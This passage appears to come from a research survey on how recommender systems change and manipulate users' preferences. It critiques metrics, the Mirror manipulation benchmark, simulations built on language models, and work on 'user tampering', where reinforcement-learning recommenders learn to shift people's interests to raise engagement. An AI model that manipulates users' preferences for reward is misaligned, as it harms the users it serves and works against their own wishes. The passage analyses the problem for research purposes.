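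Even the same slate leaves one ambiguity. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann: without normative assumptions, nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. Suppose Marta chooses between one crime novel and one fantasy novel, and her probability of choosing crime is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more she likes crime and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the book she likes more. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, she picks crime 62% of the time. If she starts reading the blurbs more carefully and $\beta$ rises to 2, she picks it 73% of the time. A researcher who assumed that $\beta$ was still 1 would conclude that $\Delta$ had doubled, although her taste had not moved at all.

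In a simulation with hand-written rules, the researcher can look up $\Delta$. This isn't possible if the researcher scores change from purchase histories or fits the artificial readers to recorded clicks.

### Tallies, vectors and answers

The crudest stand-in for a preference is a tally of what someone has consumed. If Marta has read nine crime novels and one travel memoir, her tally is (9, 1). Mondragón Briseño's book simulation uses this kind of tally. A tally requires no theory of how people choose, but it would also count a fantasy novel Marta bought for her nephew, and it leaves out books she would have loved but never saw. It also can't record dislike, because counts can't be negative.

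Tallies also continue to count interests that a user has dropped. *Beyond Static Calibration* conjectures that recommendations can therefore match a user's full history and still distort the user's true preferences.

A latent vector is meant to represent the tastes behind the purchases. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) multiplies tastes by item features, as in the bookshop example, and linear regression can estimate the tastes from the data. Suppose Marta rates a pure crime novel 0.7 and a half-crime, half-fantasy novel 0.45. Her taste for fantasy, $f$, has to satisfy 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × $f$ = 0.45, so it is 0.2. Real ratings don't fit this neatly, so regression finds the vector that fits them best.

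Latent vectors can contain negative numbers, so they can represent dislike. They also account for which books were on offer, provided the researcher has the right choice model. With the wrong model, Marta's new habit of reading blurbs will look like a change of taste. The researcher also has to decide what each number stands for. If the vector has an entry for fantasy but none for detective stories, a growing love of detective stories will appear as a change in some other entry.

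The researcher could also ask people about their preferences. Marta can explain that the fantasy novel was for her nephew, which no purchase record would show. But Franklin and colleagues point out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. People also judge a thing differently on its own than beside an alternative, so "Do you like fantasy?" and "Do you prefer fantasy to crime?" may give conflicting results.

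According to Franklin and colleagues, industry has largely dropped systems that use ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason for a shop, but not for a researcher studying manipulation, who wants to know if Marta keeps clicking on lurid thrillers that she rates badly.

### Scoring the change

Whichever stand-in the researcher picks, the next step is to turn two lists of numbers into a single score. One widely used method takes the cosine of the angle between them. If $A$ is the earlier list and $B$ the later one,

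$$\text{change} = 1 - \frac{A \cdot B}{|A||B|}$$

where $A \cdot B$ multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and $|A|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of $A$.

Suppose two readers each have a tally of books read, written as (crime novels, thrillers). One has read ten crime novels and the other two, so their tallies are (10, 0) and (2, 0). Each now reads one thriller.

- For the heavy reader, the change from (10, 0) to (10, 1) is 1 − 100 / (10 × √101), or about 0.5%.
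- For the light reader, the change from (2, 0) to (2, 1) is 1 − 4 / (2 × √5), or about 10.6%.

The same event produces a score about twenty times as high for the light reader. A study that averaged such scores would find light readers more changeable, and it would rate a shop as more influential just because it had many new customers. Converting the tallies to percentages doesn't help, because the cosine already ignores the tallies' overall size.

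A third book reveals more about a reader than an eleventh does, which could justify the higher score. But the score would then partly measure how much the researcher has learned, which brings back the identification problem.

A cumulative tally also understates complete changes in taste. Someone who reads ten crime novels one year and ten thrillers the next goes from (10, 0) to (10, 10), a change of 29%. Counting each year separately gives (10, 0) and (0, 10), a change of 100%. Separate counts keep old tastes out of the later count, but each covers fewer books, which makes the light reader's problem worse.

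A change of 100% means that the cosine is 0 and the two tallies have nothing in common. It doesn't mean that a taste has reversed, because the reader who switched to thrillers may still like crime novels. Opposite tastes would have a cosine of −1 and a change of 200%, which is possible only for vectors with negative numbers.

The cosine ignores size, so it also misses increases in how much a user wants, a change that worries many critics. If Marta's tastes double from (0.35, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2), her score is zero. The service would seem to have had no effect, even if it made her want twice as much of everything and kept her up until two in the morning.

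### A score for manipulation

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mirror, a four-stage benchmark that scores manipulation itself.

Mirror first shows each simulated user every item alone and records the chance of a click. This chance counts as the user's initial preference for the item because there are no neighbouring items or earlier recommendations to affect it. In the second stage, simple ranking strategies interact with the users to produce training data. One strategy ranks items by initial preference and another ranks them to get clicks, and the researchers mix the two sets of data in different proportions. Recommenders train on the mixture and then serve the same users in the third stage, and Mirror calculates the scores in the fourth.

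Two ordinary quantities go into the Manipulation Score. The click-through rate, $C$, is the average chance of a click across the slate. The favourite share, $F$, is the proportion of expected clicks that go to the user's favourites, meaning the $K$ items with the highest initial preference. If three items have click chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 and only the second is a favourite, then $C$ = 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 and $F$ = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. The score compares a slate $D$ with an "unbiased" ordering $U$ of the same items:

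$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F_D}{F_U + F_D},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C_D - C_U}{C_D + C_U},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

If several orderings count as unbiased, $F_U$ is the lowest favourite share among them and $C_U$ is the highest click-through rate. The formal definition judges whether an ordering is unbiased by the items' click probabilities within the slate, which can be distorted by neighbouring items. The experiments instead use the initial preferences from the first stage.

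Suppose the unbiased ordering has $C$ = 0.20 and $F$ = 0.80, and the recommender's ordering has $C$ = 0.25 and $F$ = 0.60. The $F$ term is 0.2 / 1.4 = 0.143 and the $C$ term is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111, so the score is $e^{0.254}$, or about 1.29. A score of 1 means no manipulation, and the maximum is $e^2$, about 7.39.

The second measure, Preference Shift, is for recommendations over several rounds. It compares the user's ranked list of favourites at the start, $L_0$, with the list after round $r$:

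$$PS_r = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|L_{0,:d} \cap L_{r,:d}|}{d}$$

For each depth $d$, the formula finds the fraction of the top $d$ items that the two lists share. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weight on these fractions falls as $d$ increases. Suppose Marta's top two books swap places and the rest of a long list stays the same. The lists share nothing at depth 1 and everything from depth 2 on, so the shift is $1 - p$. That is 0.1 if $p$ is 0.9 and 0.5 if $p$ is 0.5, so a published shift is hard to interpret without its $p$.

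Preference Shift also depends only on how items are ranked. If Marta's taste for crime is 0.7 and her taste for fantasy climbs from 0.2 to 0.65, the ranking of pure crime and pure fantasy novels stays the same and the score is zero. If her taste for fantasy then climbs to 0.75, fantasy overtakes crime and the score jumps.

### Four experiments

The first experiment uses the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A simulated traveller chooses between journeys that differ in time and price, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a decoy, the traveller prefers a fast, expensive journey (time 0.1, price 0.8) to a slow, cheap one (time 0.8, price 0.2), because its time and price add up to 0.9 rather than 1.0.

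When the traveller sees several journeys together, each one's appeal depends on regret, which adds up how much worse it is than each alternative on time and on price. With only the slow and fast journeys on the slate, the slow one has a regret of 0.7 for its extra time and the fast one has a regret of 0.6 for its extra price, so the fast journey still wins. Adding a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the slow journey (time 1.0, price 0.4) reverses this. The slow journey's regret stays at 0.7 because it beats the decoy on both time and price, but the fast journey's regret rises to 1.0 because the decoy is 0.4 cheaper.

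Position also matters, because the traveller always looks at the first position but looks at the second and third with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. In an example from the 2022 version of *Understanding or Manipulation*, putting the slow journey and its decoy at the top raises the click-through rate from 0.256 to 0.264 but lowers the favourite share from 0.50 to 0.24. Zhu and colleagues then trained two recommenders, DeepFM, which scores each item separately, and SetRank, which reorders a slate based on all its items together. When all the training data came from the strategy that exploits decoys, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, but a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites.

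In the second experiment, the simulated user was a neural network trained to imitate clicks in a set of web search records. The researchers took 35,000 queries with ten candidate results each, and the recommender ordered five of the ten in every interaction. Each strategy supplied half the training data. The researchers also tested LambdaFM, which is built like DeepFM but trains on pairs of items.

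| Ordering | Click-through rate | Favourite share | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 |
| For the most clicks | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 |

Reordering the same five results to get more clicks increases clicks by 18% and cuts the favourite share from 84% to 55%, a large effect for a change of order. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders which consider the whole slate exploit this effect more. The comparison between SetRank and DeepFM supports this, but LambdaFM's result does not. LambdaFM gets the highest score of the three trained systems with fewer clicks than SetRank, and the researchers cite it as proof that going against users' preferences is not always *effective* manipulation. Its score is high because the measure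 adds a term for lost favourites to a term for extra clicks, so a system that is merely bad at recommending favourites can score well above 1 and be mistaken for a skilled manipulator.

A case study on the same data has a similar weakness, because the result that Zhu and colleagues interpret as greater manipulation by SetRank could also come from random ordering. After training on slates arranged for clicks, SetRank put the user's favourite item at an average position of 2.999 out of 5 and the least favourite at 2.996, compared with 2.56 and 3.47 for DeepFM. Shuffling the slate at random would put both at an average position of 3.

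Neither of these experiments involves lasting change. The decoy makes the traveller click on a slow journey today, but the traveller's tastes are the same next week. Preference Shift was designed for longer periods, and the third experiment uses it on simulated users with tastes for ten topics. Each user has a time budget, and high-quality items use up less of it. In each of up to 20 rounds, the recommender picks one of ten random candidates to show.

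A strategy that planned for total clicks steered users towards topics with better items. It got fewer clicks than the unbiased strategy for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Its Preference Shift was 0.0203, compared with 0.0024 for the unbiased strategy, and its favourite share was 0.28, compared with 0.67. Of the two trained recommenders, the one that took account of clicks during the session had a shift of 0.0140, and the one that ignored them had a shift of 0.0074. A critic could call the planning strategy manipulative, but it also led people to better items.

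The fourth experiment again uses recorded behaviour, from players of NetEase's games. Zhu and colleagues compared three types of recommender, each in a static version that used only the user's original history and a dynamic version that added new clicks to it. The training data came from a system that had learned to maximise clicks.

| Recommender | Click-through rate | Favourite share | Preference Shift |
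|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.7575 |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.7655 |
| DIN, static | 0.4534 | 0.6917 | 0.7566 |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 | 0.6738 | 0.7640 |
| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 | 0.6947 | 0.7558 |
| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 | 0.6106 | 0.7687 |
| Trained directly for clicks | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 |

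The dynamic versions get more clicks and shift preferences more, but only by 0.007 to 0.013, and the table has no margins of error. Both differences depend on the training data. When little of that data came from the click-maximising system, the static versions shifted preferences more.

In the first row, the recommender followed users' initial preferences, and 99.98% of clicks went to items they had favoured from the start, but their preferences still shifted by 0.65. Training directly for clicks added only 0.12 to that shift. Preferences move under any recommender because the simulation adds each click to the user's history, which affects what the user likes next.

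The users in both experiments were neural networks trained on records of real people. The results therefore show only that these networks respond to order and history, although Zhu and colleagues say the experiments show real users being manipulated. The networks learned this pattern from human clicks, so the results are some evidence about people, but nobody in the study changed a real person's feed.

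### People who change for good reasons

The first version of the benchmark described manipulation as exploiting psychological weaknesses to win clicks. The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), assumes that users' behaviour truly reflects their preferences at that moment. It also assumes that a system has manipulated a user if the user's preferences change during the interaction and the change raises the platform's revenue, for example through clicks or purchases. This is narrower than counting every significant change in preference as manipulation.

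Under the revenue condition, the bookshop in Tomas's case still counts as manipulative, because he bought more books once his taste had changed. But a system that quietly pushed a political opinion without earning anything from it would not count.

Zhu and colleagues give a consequentialist argument for ignoring motives: manipulation harms users equally whether or not anyone intended it. But a consequentialist would want to know what happened to the user, and revenue is a consequence for the platform. Tomas's purchases left both him and the platform better off.

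Their assumption that behaviour reflects true preferences also has problems. It assumes away the identification problem, so the book for the nephew counts as Marta's own taste. It also fits awkwardly with the idea of exploiting weaknesses, because a click won with a decoy has to count as what the traveller truly wanted.

In the slate experiments, the benchmark detects people clicking on things they would have liked less if they had seen them alone. The decoy effect is a recognised quirk of human judgement, so it is fair to defend the first experiment as detecting that quirk rather than change as such. But comparison can also inform a choice. If Marta sees a hardback beside a paperback of the same novel at half the price, she has a good reason to want the hardback less than before. Mirror would count her first reaction as the standard and her better-informed choice as a departure from it.

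Other researchers also judge later behaviour by earlier preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* includes a reward for keeping users' current vectors aligned with their initial ones, to encode non-manipulation. Carroll and colleagues include initial preferences among the standards they use to score engagement. A departure from initial preferences is a reasonable warning sign, but defining manipulation this way would include any case where Marta came to enjoy something that conflicted with her preferences in January.

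### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin think that, however good the baseline, causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless the researcher also knows people's meta-preferences. They criticise, among other proposals, Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifts that random recommendations would not have produced. Random recommendations would have left Tomas's taste for crime near 0.2, so this penalty would discourage the change he asked for.

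In Ashton and Franklin's scheme, someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and is unhappy about disliking it has a "guilty hatred". The "righteous" versions are likes and dislikes that a person is glad to have. These categories don't show which preferences people want to have in the future. Marta may be slightly ashamed of her thrillers and still fully intend to keep them. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat preferences about one's future preferences separately, such as when one of them, who dislikes mushrooms, wants to like them.

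Adding such a wish to the calculation can change the result completely. Suppose Marta starts with tastes of (0.5, 0.5) for crime and fantasy and would like to reach (0.3, 0.7). One recommender moves her to (0.7, 0.3) and another to (0.3, 0.7). The cosine measure gives both a change of about 7%, but the second recommender has brought her to her goal, while the first has increased her distance from it from 7% to 28%. A recommender that kept her at (0.5, 0.5) would score zero for change, even though she would be no closer to her goal. Ashton and Franklin worry about people getting stuck like this, and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit is meant to measure how hard it is to leave a category.

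It isn't enough for people to end up with the preferences they want if the way they got them was objectionable. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their preferences form. Tomas may be happy to become a crime reader but still resent it if fake reviews made him one. Franklin and colleagues also warn against automatically putting meta-preferences first, since a weak one shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a recommender shouldn't stop suggesting the thrillers Marta loves just because she vaguely feels she ought to read more history.

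Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could find out what users want by showing them what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could say whether this is right, and the software could treat a wrong guess as an anomaly. A recommender could also warn people before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn about content. But to give such a warning, the system must predict its own effect on a particular person, which researchers are still struggling to measure.

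A thesis from Nijmegen, *What do you want to want?* (2022), tested the idea in a simulation where artificial users had meta-preferences and could send corrective feedback to a content-based recommender, which included it when predicting what they would like. The users' preferences did move in the directions they wanted. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the simulation supplied both the goals and a mechanism for pursuing them. The side effects are more informative. The recommender became less accurate, as one would expect when recommendations are based partly on the preferences users want to have. Recommendations and preferences also became much more alike across the simulation. The thesis therefore doesn't present the mechanism as a complete solution, since the mechanism considers only individual satisfaction.

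Ashton and Franklin admit a deeper problem, which is that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then give them what they have learned to want. The bookshop might show Marta a series of essays on why serious readers love fantasy. She starts to wish she enjoyed fantasy, the shop helps her to enjoy it, and by December she approves of every step.

Ashton and Franklin's partial answer is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. If it would be difficult, a simulation of a few weeks could reasonably hold them fixed, but one of several years probably could not.

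Asking about higher-order meta-preferences doesn't help much either, since a persistent enough system could change those too. A study could use the wishes Marta reported before she first saw the shop, but if she unexpectedly came to love poetry and was delighted, that change would count as unwanted. If it used the wishes she reports afterwards, the essays on fantasy would pass the test. Recording both would at least identify the readers whose wishes changed, and the researcher could then look at what the shop showed them in between.

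## Choosing how simulated users change, and what has been modelled so far

Suppose the bookshop shows Marta crime and fantasy novels at random, in equal numbers, for several years. She starts with a taste of 0.7 for crime and 0.2 for fantasy. If her tastes shift slightly towards every book she is shown, both end up near 0.5. If she grows keener on a genre whenever she clicks on it and cooler whenever she ignores it, she eventually loves or hates each genre. If her tastes always drift back to their usual levels, they end at 0.7 and 0.2.

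The three cases use the same recommender and books and differ only in the preference dynamics, which the researcher chose. Depending on the rule, a study that used only one could report that random slates broaden people's tastes, make them extreme or do nothing, and the result would be correct for its simulated readers.

### Users who never change

The simplest rule is that users' tastes stay fixed. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) use deliberately crude simulated users in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* because, they argue, realistic ones are at least as hard to build as good recommenders. One of these users always takes the top item on the slate, another picks at random, and a third favours items placed higher. A fourth chooses items by one attribute, such as popularity, and the researcher sets how strongly that attribute attracts or repels it.

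A simulated user that always takes the top recommended item has no tastes, so if it ends up with only bestsellers, tastes can't be the reason. Simulated users with fixed tastes are also a useful check on studies of preference change. A researcher who sees purchases narrow over time can rerun the simulation with tastes held fixed. If purchases narrow just as much, the narrowing isn't evidence that tastes changed.

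### Liking that grows with exposure

Many hand-written rules contain a feedback loop, in which people come to like what they already respond to. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each user a number $\mu_t(a)$ for interest in item $a$ at time $t$. It can be positive or negative and has no upper or lower limit. The user clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$, and the interest then moves by a fixed step $\delta(a)$:

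$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{if the user sees the item and does not click} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Marta's interest in a crime series is 0.7 and the step is 0.01. She clicks 67% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by an average of 0.67 × 0.01 − 0.33 × 0.01, or about 0.0034. As her interest grows, she clicks more often, and the average rise approaches 0.01. If she had started at −0.7, her interest would have fallen in the same way, and the rule sets no limit on the change in either direction.

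Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that a user's interest in any item the system keeps showing will degenerate if it tends to rise when it is high and fall when it is low, by more than some minimum amount. Under that condition, the recommender can affect only how fast the interest degenerates.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders over 5,000 time steps, with five items on each slate. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that was given every item's step and showed the items with the largest steps. A recommender given the user's exact current interests was second, followed by two learning algorithms that also tried out less familiar items. Interests moved slowest under random slates. All except the random recommender soon narrowed to about five items. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose limiting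 how often any item appears, which requires a catalogue that never stops growing.

There seems to be a mistake in the set-up. The researchers drew each step at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items had negative steps. For those items a click *lowers* interest, as when someone tires of a song after hearing it repeatedly, and this pulls interest back towards zero. The paper states that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under its equation this happens only for items with positive steps. If every item had a negative step, users' interests would have stayed fairly moderate under all five recommenders.

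Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tie the user's liking to the system's own estimate of it. The system gives an item a score $s$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true probability is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and equals $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones. With a score of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the system predicts that Marta will like a book with probability 67%, and the true figure is 83%. With a score of 2 the two figures are 88.1% and 88.6%, so the rule has most effect on people with mild opinions.

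The system records more likes than it predicted and raises the score. But under the equation, Marta's true probability is then above the new prediction as well, so the system has to raise the score again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary in every feature, this process can settle only where the system estimates that the user has no preferences at all. From any other starting point, its estimate of the user's preferences keeps getting stronger.

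This conclusion is close to the assumption built into the equation, that every user is always slightly more opinionated than the system estimates. The equation excludes an ordinary reader whose tastes stay the same while the system's estimate of them gradually improves.

The researchers also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. For people whose recommendations had averaged over 25% borderline nudity for a week, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, these people saw fewer of the videos than the comparison group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result is useful evidence about the remedy, but it doesn't confirm the equation, because the experiment measured what people saw and did, not how their tastes changed.

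Later rules differ mainly in what happens when people see something they dislike. In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, users' preferences move towards whatever is recommended, and an algorithm that sticks to what it has already learned can polarise users. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* uses a rule called biased assimilation, in which people accept items that fit their current views and reject those that don't. Showing Marta a fantasy novel she dislikes would make her like fantasy more under the first rule and less under the second.

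### Rules taken from psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) complain that modellers often choose such rules with little psychological evidence. They propose starting from an effect that experiments have established, writing an equation for it, and simulating it to see whether the predictions are believable. They say a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if people in it end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Jiang and colleagues' rule would probably fail that test.

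Their first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If $\pi_t$ is the list of a user's tastes and $v_t$ is the item's list of features, the rule is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t)$$

so tastes move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards whatever the system shows. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a pure fantasy novel moves Marta from (0.7, 0.2) to (0.63, 0.28). She likes fantasy more and crime less.

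The evidence for the effect is extensive, but much of it comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. A more relevant experiment showed people pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

The equation doesn't always reproduce the effect. Suppose a reader whose tastes for crime and fantasy are (0.9, 0.4) sees a novel that is half of each, or (0.5, 0.5). The exposure changes her tastes to (0.86, 0.41), which lowers the novel's value to her from 0.65 to 0.635, so she likes it slightly less. A researcher can avoid this by giving all item lists the same geometric length and starting users with lists no longer than that.

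The rule also complicates comparisons between a recommender and random slates, because random slates pull every user towards the average item in the catalogue. Users with different tastes would gradually become alike, even though nobody had selected anything for them.

In the second effect, operant conditioning, tastes move towards an item that was better than expected and away from one that was worse. A decent thriller might disappoint Marta after a run of excellent ones but delight someone used to bad ones. Curmei and colleagues admit that the link to recommenders is looser here, because much of the research was on animals and behaviourists were explaining behaviour, not preferences.

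The third is hedonic adaptation, in which enjoyment returns to a baseline. In one experiment, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. If tastes in books behave like this, the measured change depends heavily on the date of the last measurement. A researcher may find a large shift in Marta's taste for fantasy just after she spends a month reading about dragons, but none if the measurement waits until spring.

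Curmei and colleagues present all three equations as illustrations that still need testing on real data. The equations also treat seeing an item and consuming it as the same event, so a cover that Marta scrolls past counts as much as a novel she finishes. Other researchers fit the rule to records of behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues propose in their 2022 paper, instead of writing it by hand.

### Language models as users

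A newer approach simulates users with a large language model. The researcher gives the model a description of a person and a page of recommendations, and asks what that person would do. Software adds the answers to later prompts, so the simulated person has a history. Any change in taste comes from how the model responds to this growing history, rather than from an equation.

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) built users of this kind from film ratings, giving each an age, an occupation, a personality and a memory of what it liked and disliked. To test whether exposure changes the users' tastes, they had a recommender show 50 of them only action and horror films. The users rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. They tended to rate action and horror more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages, and gave lower ratings to very different genres.

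Bougie and Watanabe conclude that their simulated users replicate the exposure effect, though they say further validation is needed. There are at least two other explanations. The users' memories were filling up with action and horror films they had chosen to watch, and a model given a long list of liked horror films will naturally predict that the person likes horror. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the exposure effect. The test had no comparison group that saw the usual mix of films, which would have helped to show how much of the change came from the restricted slates.

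In a different test, the system's simulated users were given equal numbers of films that a real person had and hadn't rated, and they told the two apart with 79% accuracy. This test measures existing tastes, and a simulator could do well on it while getting changes in taste badly wrong.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users on a much larger scale. They compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each product as a short sequence of codes and produce recommendations one code at a time. About 4,900 simulated users chose office products and 19,400 chose toys. In each of 15 rounds, every user picked one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices. Every five rounds, the language model rewrote each user's profile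 based on the user's choices, while keeping the original profile as an anchor.

One measure was the overlap between different users' slates, calculated as the number of products two slates share divided by the number of different products in both. Two slates of five that share two products score 0.25. The average overlaps after 15 rounds were:

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
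| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less likely to make users' slates alike. The results for office products support this, but for toys, OneRec, a generative recommender, ended with the highest overlap between users' slates. Recommendations also became more concentrated on a few popular products under all four systems.

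These measurements describe what the system showed before users chose, so they can't be used to tell whether anyone's preferences changed. The users also had to pick something every time. If Marta disliked all five products, the recommender would still record a choice and learn from it. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not calibrate the users against real behaviour, so they present the results as comparisons between models, not estimates of what happens to real people.

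The prompt given to simulated users can matter more than the choice of recommender. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 200 users twice for eight rounds, first with instructions to explore films outside their tastes and then with instructions to rely on the system. They set the users' activity and variety-seeking to the highest level in the first run and the lowest in the second. They divided the number of film categories the system showed the explorers by the number it showed the others, so a low ratio means that trying to explore makes little difference. In one comparison, making users more exploratory preserved more variety than switching to a different recommendation algorithm.

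Feng and colleagues changed users' behaviour deliberately, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that it can also change by accident. Simulators often give each user an activity level, which should determine only how long the user browses. The researchers switched low-activity users to high activity, without altering their tastes, in SimUSER and an older simulator, Agent4Rec. Each list had 20 films spread over five pages, with the best matches first. Satisfaction scores are out of 10.

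| Simulator | Films that suit the user | Pages viewed, low → high activity | Satisfaction, low → high activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | Half | 1.00 → 3.10 | 3.18 → 7.44 |
| Agent4Rec | One in ten | 1.00 → 3.89 | 3.06 → 6.51 |
| SimUSER | Half | 4.44 → 4.97 | 4.85 → 7.12 |
| SimUSER | One in ten | 2.02 → 4.99 | 3.89 → 6.03 |

Agent4Rec's high-activity users were about twice as satisfied with a list of mostly unsuitable films as its low-activity users were with a list that was half suitable. When shown the same page, high-activity users also picked films further from their stated tastes than low-activity users did. Apparently, instructing the language model to keep browsing made its simulated users like more films.

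Real ratings show the opposite pattern. More active people gave lower ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.366 for films and −0.069 for CDs. Kim and colleagues interpret this as stricter judgement. Another possible explanation is that heavy users have already seen the films they were most likely to enjoy. The real ratings also compare different people, whereas the simulation changed one trait in the same user. Even without this comparison, the simulated satisfaction scores are a serious problem for a study of preference change. A more active user would accept more unsuitable films, the simulator would record them as the user's choices, and the researcher could mistake the result for an effect of the recommender.

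Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the model information on whether each page meets the user's usual standard before it generates the decision to continue or stop. Their simulations mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might keep the traits separate without that information. Researchers would have to test this, because the simulated user has no equation they could inspect.

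### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines what a recommender would do if it could plan around a rule for how users change, which none of the studies above shows. It considers recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement, and defines user tampering as influencing someone's opinions or interests as part of a strategy to maximise that engagement.

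They start with a causal influence diagram of a news feed. At each step $x$, the system makes a recommendation $A_x$ based on a state $S_x$, which records earlier recommendations and clicks. The recommendation leads to a new state $S_{x+1}$, and the system receives a reward $R_x$ that depends on whether the user clicked.

This diagram leaves out interests that the user's recorded state doesn't capture. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, $\theta_x$, for these interests. An arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to the next state, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$, because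 reading can change interests.

Some paths from recommendation to reward are harmless. In $A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$, the system shows an article, the user clicks on it and the system gets its reward. The new arrows create a different kind of path:

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

As with the bookshop under long-horizon training, this path to the reward runs through the user's interests. If changing those interests in some way would *increase* the reward, the system has what the researchers call an instrumental goal to make that change, and tampering is "learnable".

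A system doesn't necessarily learn every learnable strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system "exploits" tampering only if its policy makes a different recommendation, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

They also explain why some obvious remedies don't work. Several proposed ways to stop a system from interfering with its own reward function require that the recorded state reveal nothing about the hidden variable, but a recommender whose records revealed nothing about users' interests would be useless. Another option is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. That could remove the incentive to interfere, but if Marta became interested in politics without the system's influence, it might keep making recommendations based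 on her old interests.

To see whether a system would exploit tampering, they simulated a feed that recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five users had these chances of clicking at the start:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
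| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

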